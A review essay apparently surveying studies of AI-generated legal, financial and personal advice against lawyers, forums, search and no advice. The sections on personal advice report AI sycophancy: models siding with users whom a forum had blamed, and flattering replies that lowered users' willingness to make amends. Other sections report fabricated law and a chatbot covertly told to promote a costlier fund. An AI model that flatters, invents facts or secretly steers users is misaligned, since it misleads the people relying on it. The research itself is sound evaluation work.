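*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) compared legal advice from ChatGPT-4o with advice from three UK lawyers. In the first experiment, 100 UK residents read 18 short cases about traffic, planning and property law, each followed by a paragraph of advice. Each person saw nine paragraphs written by ChatGPT and nine by the lawyers. They rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half the participants were told who had written each paragraph. In a second experiment, 78 new people did the same task without being told the source.

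| | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 | +0.49 |
| Source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 | +0.12 |
| Source hidden, repeat | 7.08 | 6.82 | +0.26 |

People who didn't know the source were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice. Those who knew the source showed no clear preference, though the evidence that labelling the advice changed people's preference was weak. In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell the two kinds of advice apart and did only a little better than chance.

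Schneiders and colleagues don't know why readers preferred ChatGPT's advice. It averaged 124 words, compared with 170 for the lawyers' advice, but was harder to read, and they suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. The lawyers also had to answer in one paragraph, which they rarely do for clients.

Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was right. In one case, a council had rejected a homeowner's coloured metal fence. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer is right, a reader who confidently follows ChatGPT may give up a fence they were entitled to build, yet that confidence raises ChatGPT's rating.

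Suppose people act on 80% of a chatbot's advice and 70% of a lawyer's, whether or not it is correct. If each is wrong 20% of the time, people act on wrong advice 160 times per thousand answers from the chatbot and 140 times per thousand from the lawyer. If the chatbot is wrong only 10% of the time, people act on its wrong advice 80 times per thousand. The same willingness to act on a chatbot's advice can therefore lead to more or less harm, depending on its error rate, which these experiments do not measure.

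The baseline is also unusual. Few people who ask a chatbot about a fence would otherwise have had a planning lawyer's written opinion, and the experiments did not include a group that searched the web.

### What Reddit users report

In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied what people reported happening after they used AI on real legal matters of their own. They collected 153 such Reddit posts from January 2023 to January 2026, drawn from three legal forums and three forums about AI products. In 77% of the posts, the AI had drafted a letter or other document.

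Owens and colleagues counted an outcome as favourable if the writer reported a concrete benefit, such as recovered money or a dismissed claim, and credited the AI at least in part. Favourable outcomes were reported in 44.1% of housing posts, compared with 17.2% of posts about family, divorce and probate. Another 6.9% of posts in this second group reported harm.

The samples are small. The housing figure is 15 of 34 posts. The family figures fit 5 and 2 of 29 posts, although the paper elsewhere lists 40 posts in that category. Assuming 29 family posts and accounting only for sampling error, the 95% confidence interval for the 27-point gap is about 5 to 49 points.

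Even a precisely measured gap wouldn't show that AI works better in housing disputes. Many posts described no clear outcome, so the 44.1% figure doesn't mean that the other 55.9% failed. Some housing disputes are about sums that a firm letter can settle. In one, the landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a letter that cited the relevant law. Reported outcomes also varied with the opponent. When the other side was an individual without a lawyer, 50% of posts reported a favourable outcome, compared with 26% when the individual had a lawyer. If the other side has a lawyer more often in family disputes, those disputes would go worse with or without AI.

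The posts include no comparison group of similar tenants who didn't use AI. The landlord might have waived the fee just as quickly for a template letter from a housing charity's website.

The people who post are also not representative of everyone who uses AI. Say 300 of 1,000 users win their dispute and 700 lose. If 10% of the winners and 1% of the losers post about it on Reddit, 30 posts will report a win and 7 a loss. That makes 81% of the posts wins, although only 30% of the users won. Those users might have won just as often by using a search engine.

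Owens and colleagues acknowledge that the posts may over-represent successful and unusual cases and that some may be advertising. A person whose chatbot never mentioned a right of appeal may also not know that there is anything to report, and someone in the middle of a lawsuit has good reason not to post about it. Bad outcomes can be over-represented too, because people often go to a legal forum when something has already gone wrong.

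The balance of good and bad outcomes is uncertain even within the sample. The paper reports roughly 20 favourable stories for every adverse one, but its breakdown by type of opponent implies 53 favourable and 5 adverse, or about 11 to 1. Even if the 20 posts with no outcome in that breakdown were all favourable, the ratio would be below 15 to 1.

The posts are more useful for showing how AI legal advice goes wrong. About 13% described invented or incorrect law or citations. One user nearly failed to serve court papers on a defendant because the AI had made up the court's address. Only 17% of posters mentioned checking the AI's output independently, although others may have checked without saying so.

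### Complaints about financial firms

Official records avoid the bias that arises when only some people choose to report their outcomes afterwards. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit agencies, and its database shows whether the firm gave the consumer any relief, such as a refund or a corrected record. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) examines whether consumers who wrote their complaints with AI got relief more often.

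The researchers ran 1.1 million complaints from 2015 to 2024 through a commercial AI detector. They counted a complaint as AI-written if the detector estimated at least a 99% probability that AI wrote it, and as human-written if the estimate was 5% or less. The share of AI-written complaints was close to zero before ChatGPT's release and reached 9.8% by March 2024. The low early figure suggests the detector rarely mistakes human writing for AI. The detector can't identify complaints from people who asked a chatbot what to argue and then wrote in their own words.

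After ChatGPT's release, firms gave relief in 49.3% of AI-written complaints and 39.9% of human-written ones. If "no relief" counts as the bad outcome, the risk difference is −9.4 percentage points (interval −10.4 to −8.4). But consumers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have had stronger cases or different kinds of complaint.

Shin and colleagues dealt with this through instrumental variables, a method that looks for something that makes people more likely to use AI but has no other influence on whether they get relief. They used two features of the consumer's zip code: the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. In its simplest form, the calculation is

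Effect of AI = difference in relief rates between areas ÷ difference in AI use between areas

If consumers used AI for 10% of complaints in one area and 6% in another, and the relief rates were 40.3% and 40.0%, the estimated effect would be 0.3 ÷ 0.04 = 7.5 percentage points. The actual model first predicts AI use from the two features, then uses the unpredicted part as a stand-in for hidden differences between consumers. It also adjusts for the month, state, product, type of issue, local income and education, and the content of the complaint. It estimates a gain of 6.9 percentage points in the relief rate, with an interval from 4.9 to 8.9.

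The method fails if the two features affect relief in some other way, for instance because people with limited English write weaker complaints. Shin and colleagues tested for this in about 625,000 complaints filed before ChatGPT's release and found no significant link between either feature and relief.

That check is weak because differences between areas are too noisy to separate a 7-point benefit from none. If consumers used AI for 10% of complaints, the model's estimates imply that going from an area with no households online to one with every household online would raise the relief rate by only about half a point through AI use. The older complaints are compatible with a direct effect of internet access anywhere between lowering the relief rate by several points and raising it by two or three. The narrow published interval probably comes more from comparing complaints that look alike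 than from differences between areas, and that comparison can't rule out hidden differences between their writers.

Three experiments with 1,010 people provide stronger causal evidence. Participants imagined handling complaints for a financial firm and rated how likely they were to offer compensation, from 1 to 7. They read real complaints, some in their original wording and others polished by ChatGPT without changing the facts. The polished versions scored about 0.3 points higher in two experiments and 0.17 higher in the third, which matched the two versions for length. Participants saw randomly assigned versions, so the writers' characteristics can't explain the difference. But the decisions were hypothetical, and ChatGPT was editing complaints rather than advising anyone on whether to make one.

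The baseline in the complaints data is text that looks human-written. Its writers may have used Google, a template, a relative's help or nothing, so it is not a search baseline. It also doesn't fit people who would never have complained without AI, since their chance of relief through the complaints system would have been zero. Relief can also differ from a correct result, because a consumer who accepts a small refund when the firm owed a large one counts as a success.

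### Lawsuits without a lawyer

American court records suggest the opposite. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) that people filed in federal court without a lawyer. The analysis flagged probable AI use based on even sentence lengths, varied wording and vocabulary typical of AI. Among closed cases filed after ChatGPT's release, courts dismissed 61.1% of those with flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, even though the flagged complaints cited more law. Judgments for either side were too rare to show a difference in win rates.

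By making drafting easier, AI may have led people to file weak claims they would once have dropped, without making anyone's case worse. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model this as a choice between hiring a lawyer, representing oneself and giving up. Easier drafting draws people from both other options into representing themselves. If the case is dismissed, someone who would otherwise have given up loses only time and a $405 filing fee. Someone who would have hired a lawyer could lose far more, because the lawyer might have won the case.

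Timing may also distort the comparison. Dismissals tend to end cases early, and among recent lawsuits only the quick ones have finished. Because AI use has grown, flagged complaints are probably newer on average, which would raise their dismissal rate even if AI made no difference. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) avoids this problem by including only cases that could be followed for the same length of time. It found little change in how self-represented cases ended as their share rose from about 11% to 16.8%. But its figures mix AI users with everyone else. If 15% of complaints involved AI and courts dismissed those 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate would rise by only about one point.

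The two sets of records can be consistent with each other. A firm may settle a complaint because the complaint is clear and looks professional, but a federal judge has to decide whether the alleged facts support a legal claim.

### A trial that would measure errors

A trial of legal advice would need to keep to one jurisdiction, such as England and Wales, because an answer that is right there may be wrong in Scotland. Participants could each handle a common problem, such as an eviction notice, a creditor's court claim, unpaid wages or a refused benefit. They should receive the actual, dated letters and contracts and write their own questions, because a trial that supplied ready-made prompts would not measure how many key facts people leave out. In *LexPilot* (2026), a study of Chinese civil cases, students without legal training included 68% of the key facts when they described a case to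 a legal assistant, compared with 87% for law students, though only 16 students took part.

Researchers would randomly assign each person to use a current chatbot, to use a search engine with AI summaries removed and chatbots blocked, or to get no help. The no-help group would represent people who would not have looked anything up. Everyone would then state what they would do next and by what date, and draft any letter or form they needed to send.

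Lawyers would agree on the acceptable answers beforehand and mark the responses without knowing which arm they came from. AI-written prose could reveal the arm, so participants should enter their decisions in short, fixed fields that the lawyers mark before they see any letters. False statements of law should count against a response, and "I don't know" should have its own category.

Missed deadlines also need a separate count. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) describes immigrants who relied on unverified advice from people who weren't lawyers and missed the deadline to obtain legal residency. On a combined measure, someone who gets four steps right and the deadline wrong would score 80%, even though they may have lost the whole case. Only dates that are too late should count as missed, since a person who acts too early usually loses little.

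If 10% of search users and 13% of chatbot users missed the deadline, a trial where each person handled one case would need about 1,800 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need fewer people if each handled several cases.

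## Financial advice compared with what people do now

It can take decades to find out whether advice about saving and investing was good, so a trial that measured outcomes would have to follow people for most of their lives. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, used a simulation instead. They asked roughly 1,000 US adults to write the messages they would send a chatbot about their finances, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answer them. They then calculated what would happen to people who followed such answers from age 22 until death. They compared the results mainly with the respondents' present behaviour, and also with the best choices according to an economic model.

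### How the simulation works

The economic model is a life-cycle model, which calculates how to spread spending and investment over a lifetime when wages, jobs and share prices are uncertain. It assumes that people prefer steady spending to spending that swings between high and low. They should therefore save while they earn, draw on their savings if they lose a job, and gradually spend them in retirement. Young people can usually take the risk of holding more shares because they have decades of wages ahead of them.

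The team kept 952 of the 999 people who completed the survey. Each wrote three messages: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year and one asking how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only a third mentioned a dollar amount.

The simulation follows 1,000 invented people one year at a time. Choukhmane and colleagues illustrate a single year with a 22-year-old who earns $29,480 and has no savings:

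1. The program randomly picks the messages of a respondent of similar age, income and employment status. In the example, they come from a 23-year-old who earns $30,000 and wants to invest fairly safely.
2. It replaces the respondent's figures with those of the simulated person.
3. GPT-5.2 replies in at most 200 words. Here it suggests building an emergency fund, saving or investing 15–30% of income, and buying a cheap fund that tracks the whole stock market.
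4. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the reply into amounts: $22,847 to spend, $1,000 for bonds and $5,633 for shares.
5. The program randomly draws the year's changes in pay, employment and investment returns. At 23, this person earns $36,528 and has savings of $7,267.

The cycle repeats up to the age of 89, with a new respondent's messages each year.

The fourth step involves a good deal of interpretation. The $6,633 saved is 22.5% of income, the midpoint of the recommended range, but GPT-5.2's reply also gave $50 to $200 a month as an acceptable amount, which is at most $2,400 a year. The reply also recommended building up three to six months of essential expenses as part of a "base first". On the budget in the same reply, three months of expenses would come to roughly $4,000 to $5,000, yet the conversion puts only $1,000 into safe assets. A reader could reasonably have saved about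 a third as much and bought no shares that year. A single example doesn't show how often this happens, but the simulated savings depend on the conversion rules as well as the advice.

### How the advice compares with present behaviour

| | Respondents now | Following GPT-5.2's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Own shares | about two-thirds | over 99% |
| Portion of savings in shares, among owners | about 40% | 20 to 30 points higher |
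| Change in that portion with age | flat or rising | falls after 45 |
| Savings below $10,000 | more than 20% at every age | almost nobody after 30 |

On all four measures, following the advice would move most respondents closer to the economic model. GPT-5.2 also recommended few risky bets. Many of the simulated people ended up with some individual shares, gold or cryptocurrency, but these typically made up only 2–3% of a holder's savings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

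The advice handled job loss poorly. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting their spending by about half too, even though they had savings to draw on. In the economic model, spending hardly falls. Whether the advice does marginal harm depends on what unemployed people do now. Choukhmane and colleagues call the drop in spending consistent with studies of real households but don't say how large the drop in those studies was. If real households cut their spending by much less than half, the advice would be worse than what they do now.

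In retirement, the advice was too frugal by the standard of the economic model. At least 85% of the recommended withdrawals were no more than 4% of savings a year, the rate in a popular rule of thumb. People in the economic model almost never withdraw so little. It reproduces GPT-5.2's advice only if people are assumed to value spending next year about 4% more than the same spending this year, whereas the usual assumption is that they value it less.

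People already do better than the advice at rebalancing their savings. When share prices rise, shares make up a larger part of a person's savings than planned, and in the economic model the person sells some to restore the balance. People who followed GPT-5.2 left the whole change in place, whereas an earlier study found that real investors left about half of it. The advice mostly concerned where to put new savings, which may explain the difference. GPT-5.2 also had no memory of what it had recommended the year before, so a chatbot that remembers its users might do better.

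Choukhmane and colleagues then replaced the respondents' messages with their own detailed message, which listed the person's income and accounts, stated assumptions about taxes and returns, and referred to life-cycle planning. Spending now fell less after a job loss, and only 9% of retirement withdrawals were at or below 4%, but people still didn't rebalance their investments. The Oxford trial similarly found that chatbots did better with a full vignette than with participants' own messages. But Choukhmane and colleagues' message also specified which theory GPT-5.2 should apply, and they judged the answers by that theory, so some of the improvement comes from naming it.

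### Differences between the people who ask

To test whether the advice depends on who asks, the team reran the simulation with messages from one group at a time, keeping luck in jobs and markets the same. Savings at age 60 were 4.1% lower with messages from women than with messages from men, 4.1% lower with messages from people who knew less about finance, and 5.7% lower with messages from people who had never asked an AI about money. The first two gaps arose mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares, and the third because it recommended saving less. These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 7% for the gap between women and men.

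GPT-5.2 might advise women to put less of their money in shares because women write different messages, or because it responds differently to the same message when the writer says she is a woman. To separate these explanations, the researchers took the 83% of messages that didn't mention the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to each. With the same label, GPT-5.2 recommended putting 0.92 percentage points less in shares in response to women's messages than to men's. Labelling the writer a woman rather than a man lowered the recommendation by 0.54 points, holding the writer's actual gender constant. Differences in the messages therefore account for about two-thirds of the total 1.46-point gap.

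That split is rough, since the standard errors are compatible with anything from about half to almost four-fifths. It also explains a smaller gap than the original one. With all the messages included, the recommended shares differed by 3.48 points, and the difference was largest among people who stated their gender.

None of these gaps measures marginal harm. A woman who holds fewer shares because she wants less risk hasn't made a mistake, and women's investments differ from men's in this way without AI. To learn whether GPT-5.2 widens or narrows the gap, researchers would have to compare the gap in its advice with the gap in what men and women own now.

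### Problems with the comparison

The survey respondents and the simulated people lived under different conditions. Nobody in the simulation can borrow, so nobody has a student loan or a credit card balance. A 40-year-old respondent with $5,000 in savings may have spent ten years paying off debts, while the simulated 40-year-old never had any. Part of the difference between the two groups would therefore remain even if chatbots had no effect. A fairer test would apply people's present saving habits to the same simulated wages and markets.

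The verdict also depends on the economic model. Under this one, young people do best with very high shareholdings, so GPT-5.2's advice to build up cash first counts against it. Choukhmane and colleagues point out that young people would do better with fewer shares in a model where wages tend to fall along with share prices, because they could lose their jobs and savings in the same slump. Low withdrawals in retirement could also make sense for someone who wants to leave money to their children, although almost no respondents mentioned this.

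A different benchmark can make the same portfolio look worse. The University of St. Gallen's *Be careful financial advice from AI comes with risks* describes a test that compared three chatbots' portfolios with a single cheap fund holding shares from around the world, and warns that chatbots can repeat or amplify human investment biases. A portfolio with even a little gold departs from that benchmark, but it may still be a large improvement for the third of Americans in the survey who own no shares.

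The simulation has no search arm either. People who decide to sort out their savings might find the same index fund through a search engine or a money forum, so the chatbot's advantage over search could be much smaller than its advantage over what people do now.

The simulation assumes that everyone follows the advice exactly every year for up to 68 years. Choukhmane and colleagues acknowledge this and leave people's actual responses to later research.

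### How far people follow the advice

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 400 South Korean employees whose workplace pensions let them choose their own investments. Participants divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, then saw an AI recommendation and could change their choices. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see either an aggressive portfolio, with 30% in one of the two riskiest products, or a cautious one that spread the money over ten products. Half of each group also saw a short explanation. Participants received a bonus that depended on how their chosen portfolio performed in a computer simulation.

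The researchers placed each person's final portfolio on a line between the two recommendations, with the cautious one at 0 and the aggressive one at 1. The two groups would have ended up 1 apart if everyone had followed the advice fully, and about 0 apart if everyone had ignored it. They ended up 0.37 apart, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.43. About 81% of participants changed their portfolios, and nearly all of these moved towards the recommendation, typically about halfway. The explanation made no detectable difference.

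If people in the American simulation moved only 37% of the way towards the advice, the benefits would be considerably smaller. Someone with 40% of their savings in shares who was advised to hold 65% would move to about 49%. But people can ask again, and if they moved 37% of the remaining distance each year, they would be above 60% after five years. Nobody has tested whether people keep moving towards the advice in this way, and saving a fifth of one's income is much harder than changing the percentages in a table.

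The advice changed how much risk people took, but the experiment found no improvement in their expected return for that risk. About 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but this was true of only 3%.

Every group in the Korean experiment received advice, and neither portfolio was the right answer, so the experiment can't produce an error rate. Participants also committed to a portfolio before they saw the recommendation, which may have anchored them, as in the before-and-after trials of medical advice.

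Whether people follow advice also depends on the decision. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another person, and the others had no discussion. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they chose to give. Generosity is a matter of personal values, so people may be more open to advice about fund fees, which few understand well.

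Survey answers about AI advice are also ambiguous. *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, reports that 38% of young investors surveyed thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on AI output, but 86% understood that they needed to check the sources.

### When a chatbot promotes the worse fund

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested advice on a choice that does have a right answer. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while fund B took 6 units and 3%. For a payment of x, the final value is

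(x − fee per payment) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index

Both funds grow at the same rate, so the better choice doesn't depend on the market or on a person's willingness to take risks. Fund A is better for payments of up to 66 units and fund B for larger ones. With payments of 50, for example, A gives 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 before growth and B gives 44 × 0.97 = 42.7.

The researchers instructed a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to promote one of the funds, chosen at random, and didn't tell participants this. In another version, they presented the chatbot as the bank's and told participants that the bank's bonus depended on their choice. In a further group, each person talked to another participant, who earned a commission if that person chose a particular fund.

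| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. Compared with that baseline, the bank's chatbot lowered the error rate by more than 23 points when it promoted the better fund and raised it by 29 points when it promoted the worse one. Telling people about the bank's conflict of interest gave them no detectable protection. When promoting the worse fund, the chatbot led to an error rate about 14 points higher than a person on commission did, so a chatbot can do marginal harm compared with a human adviser who has the same conflict of interest.

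Greubel and colleagues ran the different versions on different days, so they did not randomly assign who got advice. Adjusting for differences between the groups barely changed the results. The contrast between 87.2% and 34.4% is the most reliable result because the fund the chatbot promoted was chosen at random.

The break-even formula from the caseworker experiment gives (63.7 − 34.4) ÷ (87.2 − 34.4), or about 55%. A chatbot that recommended the better fund less often than that would do more harm than good. When the researchers simply asked the same model which fund was better, it was right in 99% of 1,000 cases. If people followed it as readily as they followed the promoting chatbot, about 87% would choose well. The model could easily work out the answer, so the danger in this experiment came from the instruction to promote a fund. However, the model had the exact fees and payment, which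 people describing their own finances may leave out.

The error rate is also a poor guide to how much money people lose. The worse fund costs about 2% of the final value for someone who pays in 50 units each time, and about 17% for someone who pays in 20.

### Trials with a search engine or an ordinary website

At least one trial of investment decisions included a search engine group. In *The double-edged mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues assigned 374 people to use a search engine, a chatbot or no extra source. According to LeCompte, in *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research*, participants first chose between cash, an ordinary share fund and a fund selected on environmental and social grounds, knowing only the options' names. They then reconsidered using their assigned tool, and those who chose a fund received its return.

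Chatbot users were more likely to buy a fund and to stay invested than people in the other two groups. They also seemed to find investing easier and felt more confident about it. But when the researchers had led participants to believe something, chatbot users could get the chatbot to confirm it, even though the chatbot wasn't biased.

The result supports the simulation's finding that chatbots encourage people to own shares, and it suggests that search does so less effectively. But with about 125 people per arm, a difference between two arms would have a margin of error of up to about 12 percentage points. A higher rate of investing also doesn't necessarily mean a lower error rate, because buying shares is a mistake for someone who needs the money for next month's rent.

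*Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the FCA, reports a British experiment that scored people's choices as right or wrong. Participants chose the most suitable savings account for an invented person. One group read a page of questions and answers written by people and modelled on popular guidance websites, another had only a chatbot with AI-written replies, and a third had both. People with only the chatbot chose the right account less often than those with only the page, and adding the chatbot to the page didn't help.

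This chatbot was much more limited than a modern one. People given it could only pick from a few ready-made questions, and many never opened it, so they read less than the people given the page. Those who did use it still made worse choices, but that comparison is less reliable because they had chosen to use it. The FCA's *Money talks* also reports in its annexes that people who had seen the chatbot were more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future, so satisfaction surveys would not have revealed the problem.

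### Scoring answers without users

In a 2026 test, the UK consumer group Which? put 15 common money questions to the free versions of five AI tools. Its researchers scored each answer out of 20 on each of five qualities, including accuracy, relevance and clarity. Average accuracy ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Google's Gemini.

Some of the mistakes could cost people money. ChatGPT described a product that didn't exist when asked for the best savings rates. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear in search results, quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. The tools did better on simple questions, such as how much the state pension is worth. When Which? asked how large a mortgage it could get, three of them also asked for both salary and deposit, while the other two asked only for salary.

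An accuracy score of 67% is an average of marks, not the share of answers that were right, so an answer that omits a useful detail can score the same as one that gets a single figure disastrously wrong. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative. If marks typically varied by 25 percentage points between questions, each tool's average would be uncertain by about 13 points either way, which is more than the gap between the best and worst tools.

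The test also had no users and no baseline, so it doesn't show whether a reader would have noticed the outdated tax rate, or how often people who looked it up themselves would have found the right one. Which? could have set a baseline by giving the same 15 questions to people with a search engine and marking their answers on the same scale. The search engine would have had to exclude AI Overviews, which scored 61% for accuracy, between Gemini and ChatGPT.

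## Personal advice compared with forum posts and with no advice

Questions such as how to stop wasting evenings or whether to forgive a friend have no agreed right answer, so researchers can't calculate an ordinary error rate for the advice. Instead, they have asked people to rate it, treated a forum's verdict as the right answer, or measured what people felt and did afterwards.

### Reddit's best replies against GPT-4o and GPT-5

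In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) compared advice from chatbots with advice from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. These threads contain the forum users' advice itself, unlike the Reddit posts on legal disputes, in which people described what AI had done for them.

The team took 50 requests for advice and collected four replies to each: the top-voted comment, a comment at the 90th percentile of votes in the same thread, and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Each of 161 raters judged the replies to two requests without knowing who had written them. They scored each reply from 1 to 7 on how likely it was to work, how clear and thorough it was, how supportive it was, how well it fitted the person's situation, and how far it was written to please more than to guide. They also said whether they would go back to the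 same source. Then they ranked the four replies to each request twice, once for overall effectiveness and once for benefit over the following months.

Both models beat both Reddit comments on all six scores and in both rankings, and their lead was larger when raters considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on everything except aiming to please, where GPT-5 scored higher. The two models were level in the overall ranking. Kumar and colleagues write that raters preferred GPT-4o for long-term benefit, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

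Kumar and colleagues call their raters experts but concede that the word may not strictly apply. The raters qualified by working as teachers, recruiters, therapists or personal trainers, or in similar jobs. The abstract's total of 210 raters includes 49 who saw only edited replies in a second study.

Top-voted comments make the forum look better than it is for most people who post there. Votes come in after the comments do, so someone who needs help right away doesn't yet know which comment will get the most votes. The team also started from the forum's top 1,000 requests and dropped threads without a usable comment at the 90th percentile. Suppose comments average 4 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten would average about 5.5, but a person who gets a single reply would get a 4 on average, and a person who gets none would be at the no-advice baseline.

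The raters still preferred the models' advice, so they would probably have preferred it to ordinary comments by a wider margin. The comparison was unfair to the forum in one respect, because the raters judged each comment separately, while people who read a thread can compare several strangers' experiences.

The models may also have seen some of the threads during training, since all 50 dated from April 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o beat the top comment again on 20 posts from November 2025, but three of the paper's co-authors did the rating.

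### What the ratings reward

The second study suggests that length may have helped the models. Across its 25 posts, the top Reddit comments averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's replies averaged 191. Reddit comments that a language model revised on its own grew to 317 words and ranked best overall. Those it revised using suggestions from the first study's raters stayed at about 120 words and ranked last. This is weak evidence, because the two versions differed in more than length.

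Tone matters too, and the evidence for that is better. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite comments telling Reddit users that they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. The rewrites acknowledged the user's point of view but kept the verdict and were about the same length. The 200 participants rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale. Rewriting chatbots' replies similarly raised ratings by only 0.13 points, presumably because the original replies were already tactful. The team chose comments that the rewriting had changed a good deal, so the average effect on Reddit comments would be smaller.

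A tactful reply may well be more useful than a blunt one, and participants expected the user to be more likely to listen to it, but they were guessing about somebody else. Likewise, a teacher who scores a plan for getting up at six as "likely to be effective" is predicting what a stranger will do. Kumar and colleagues didn't follow up with the strangers, and they acknowledge that they measured perceived quality rather than changes in behaviour or well-being.

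### A forum's verdict as the right answer

People can rate advice highly even when it moves them in the wrong direction. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was at fault. The forum had blamed the poster in every case, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

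The forum's error rate is 0% only because the researchers used its verdict as the reference answer, so the gap of 51 percentage points between the AI and the forum does not measure marginal harm. Individual commenters often disagree with the majority, and a person who reads only the first few replies may get the opposite verdict. A test that uses only posts where the forum found the poster at fault also can't separate flattery from poor judgement, since a coin toss would clear the poster half the time.

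Reddit may also be an unusually harsh baseline. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* makes this objection on the grounds that arguing is the norm there. In its experiment, people discussed a donation to charity. ChatGPT endorsed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. The AI was still more agreeable, but people who aren't on Reddit also agree with each other fairly often.

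Cheng and colleagues then tested how such agreement affects people. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the forum had blamed them, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt about 1.0 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about 0.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies as better and trusted it more.

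AI wrote the replies in both arms, so these experiments compare two kinds of chatbot rather than a chatbot with a forum. They measured intentions, and in the third experiment nobody had established who was to blame, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been right. Even so, the advice that people rated higher left them less willing to repair a relationship, which is a good reason not to treat ratings as a substitute for outcomes.

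Newer models still side with both parties to a conflict. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave four of them 1,000 conflicts, each told once from each party's side, and counted how often a model told both parties they were not at fault. DeepSeek did so in 43% of cases in its consumer app and 82% through its API. On most other measures, such as softening criticism that forum users thought was deserved, the consumer apps were more sycophantic. Researchers mostly test models through the API, so their figures may overstate or understate sycophancy in the apps.

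### The same financial advice in three styles

Because length and tone affect ratings, a comparison of sources is easier to interpret if the content stays the same. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, wrote one recommendation for each of eight money problems and presented it in three styles, keeping the facts, figures and main reasoning the same. The AI style was neutral and analytical, the expert style was structured around principles, like a financial planner's advice, and the peer style was informal and drew on experience, like a forum post. Each of 285 US adults rated the advice on four problems, with correct source labels, false ones or none.

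The planner's style scored higher than the AI style on nine of ten ratings, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. The gap in willingness to rely on the advice was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the planner's version would be higher than one of the AI version about 56% of the time. Participants found the forum style easier to read than the AI style and less likely to mislead, but they thought its author knew less. The forum and AI styles didn't differ detectably in overall quality, trust or willingness to rely on the advice.

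That contrasts with the models' clear lead over Reddit in the self-discipline study. One explanation is that the models' replies in that study contained more or better advice. Another is that Kapadia and colleagues wrote their own forum posts, which may have been more careful than real ones.

The three versions of each recommendation were equally right or wrong, so a style that makes people rely more on the advice increases both the harm from a bad recommendation and the benefit from a good one. False labels had this kind of effect, as participants rated AI-style advice 0.42 standard deviations higher for quality when it was presented as a planner's or a forum user's than when it had no label. But the advice was for an invented person, and no money was at stake.

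### Personal advice against a chat about hobbies

The UK AI Security Institute, which also ran the trial on political facts, studied personal advice from GPT-4o and asked people weeks later what they had done. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 UK residents, who each chose health, careers or relationships as a topic. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a personal problem on their topic, with versions of GPT-4o that differed in their safety instructions, how practical their advice was and whether they had the person's details. The control group talked to GPT-4o about hobbies and interests.

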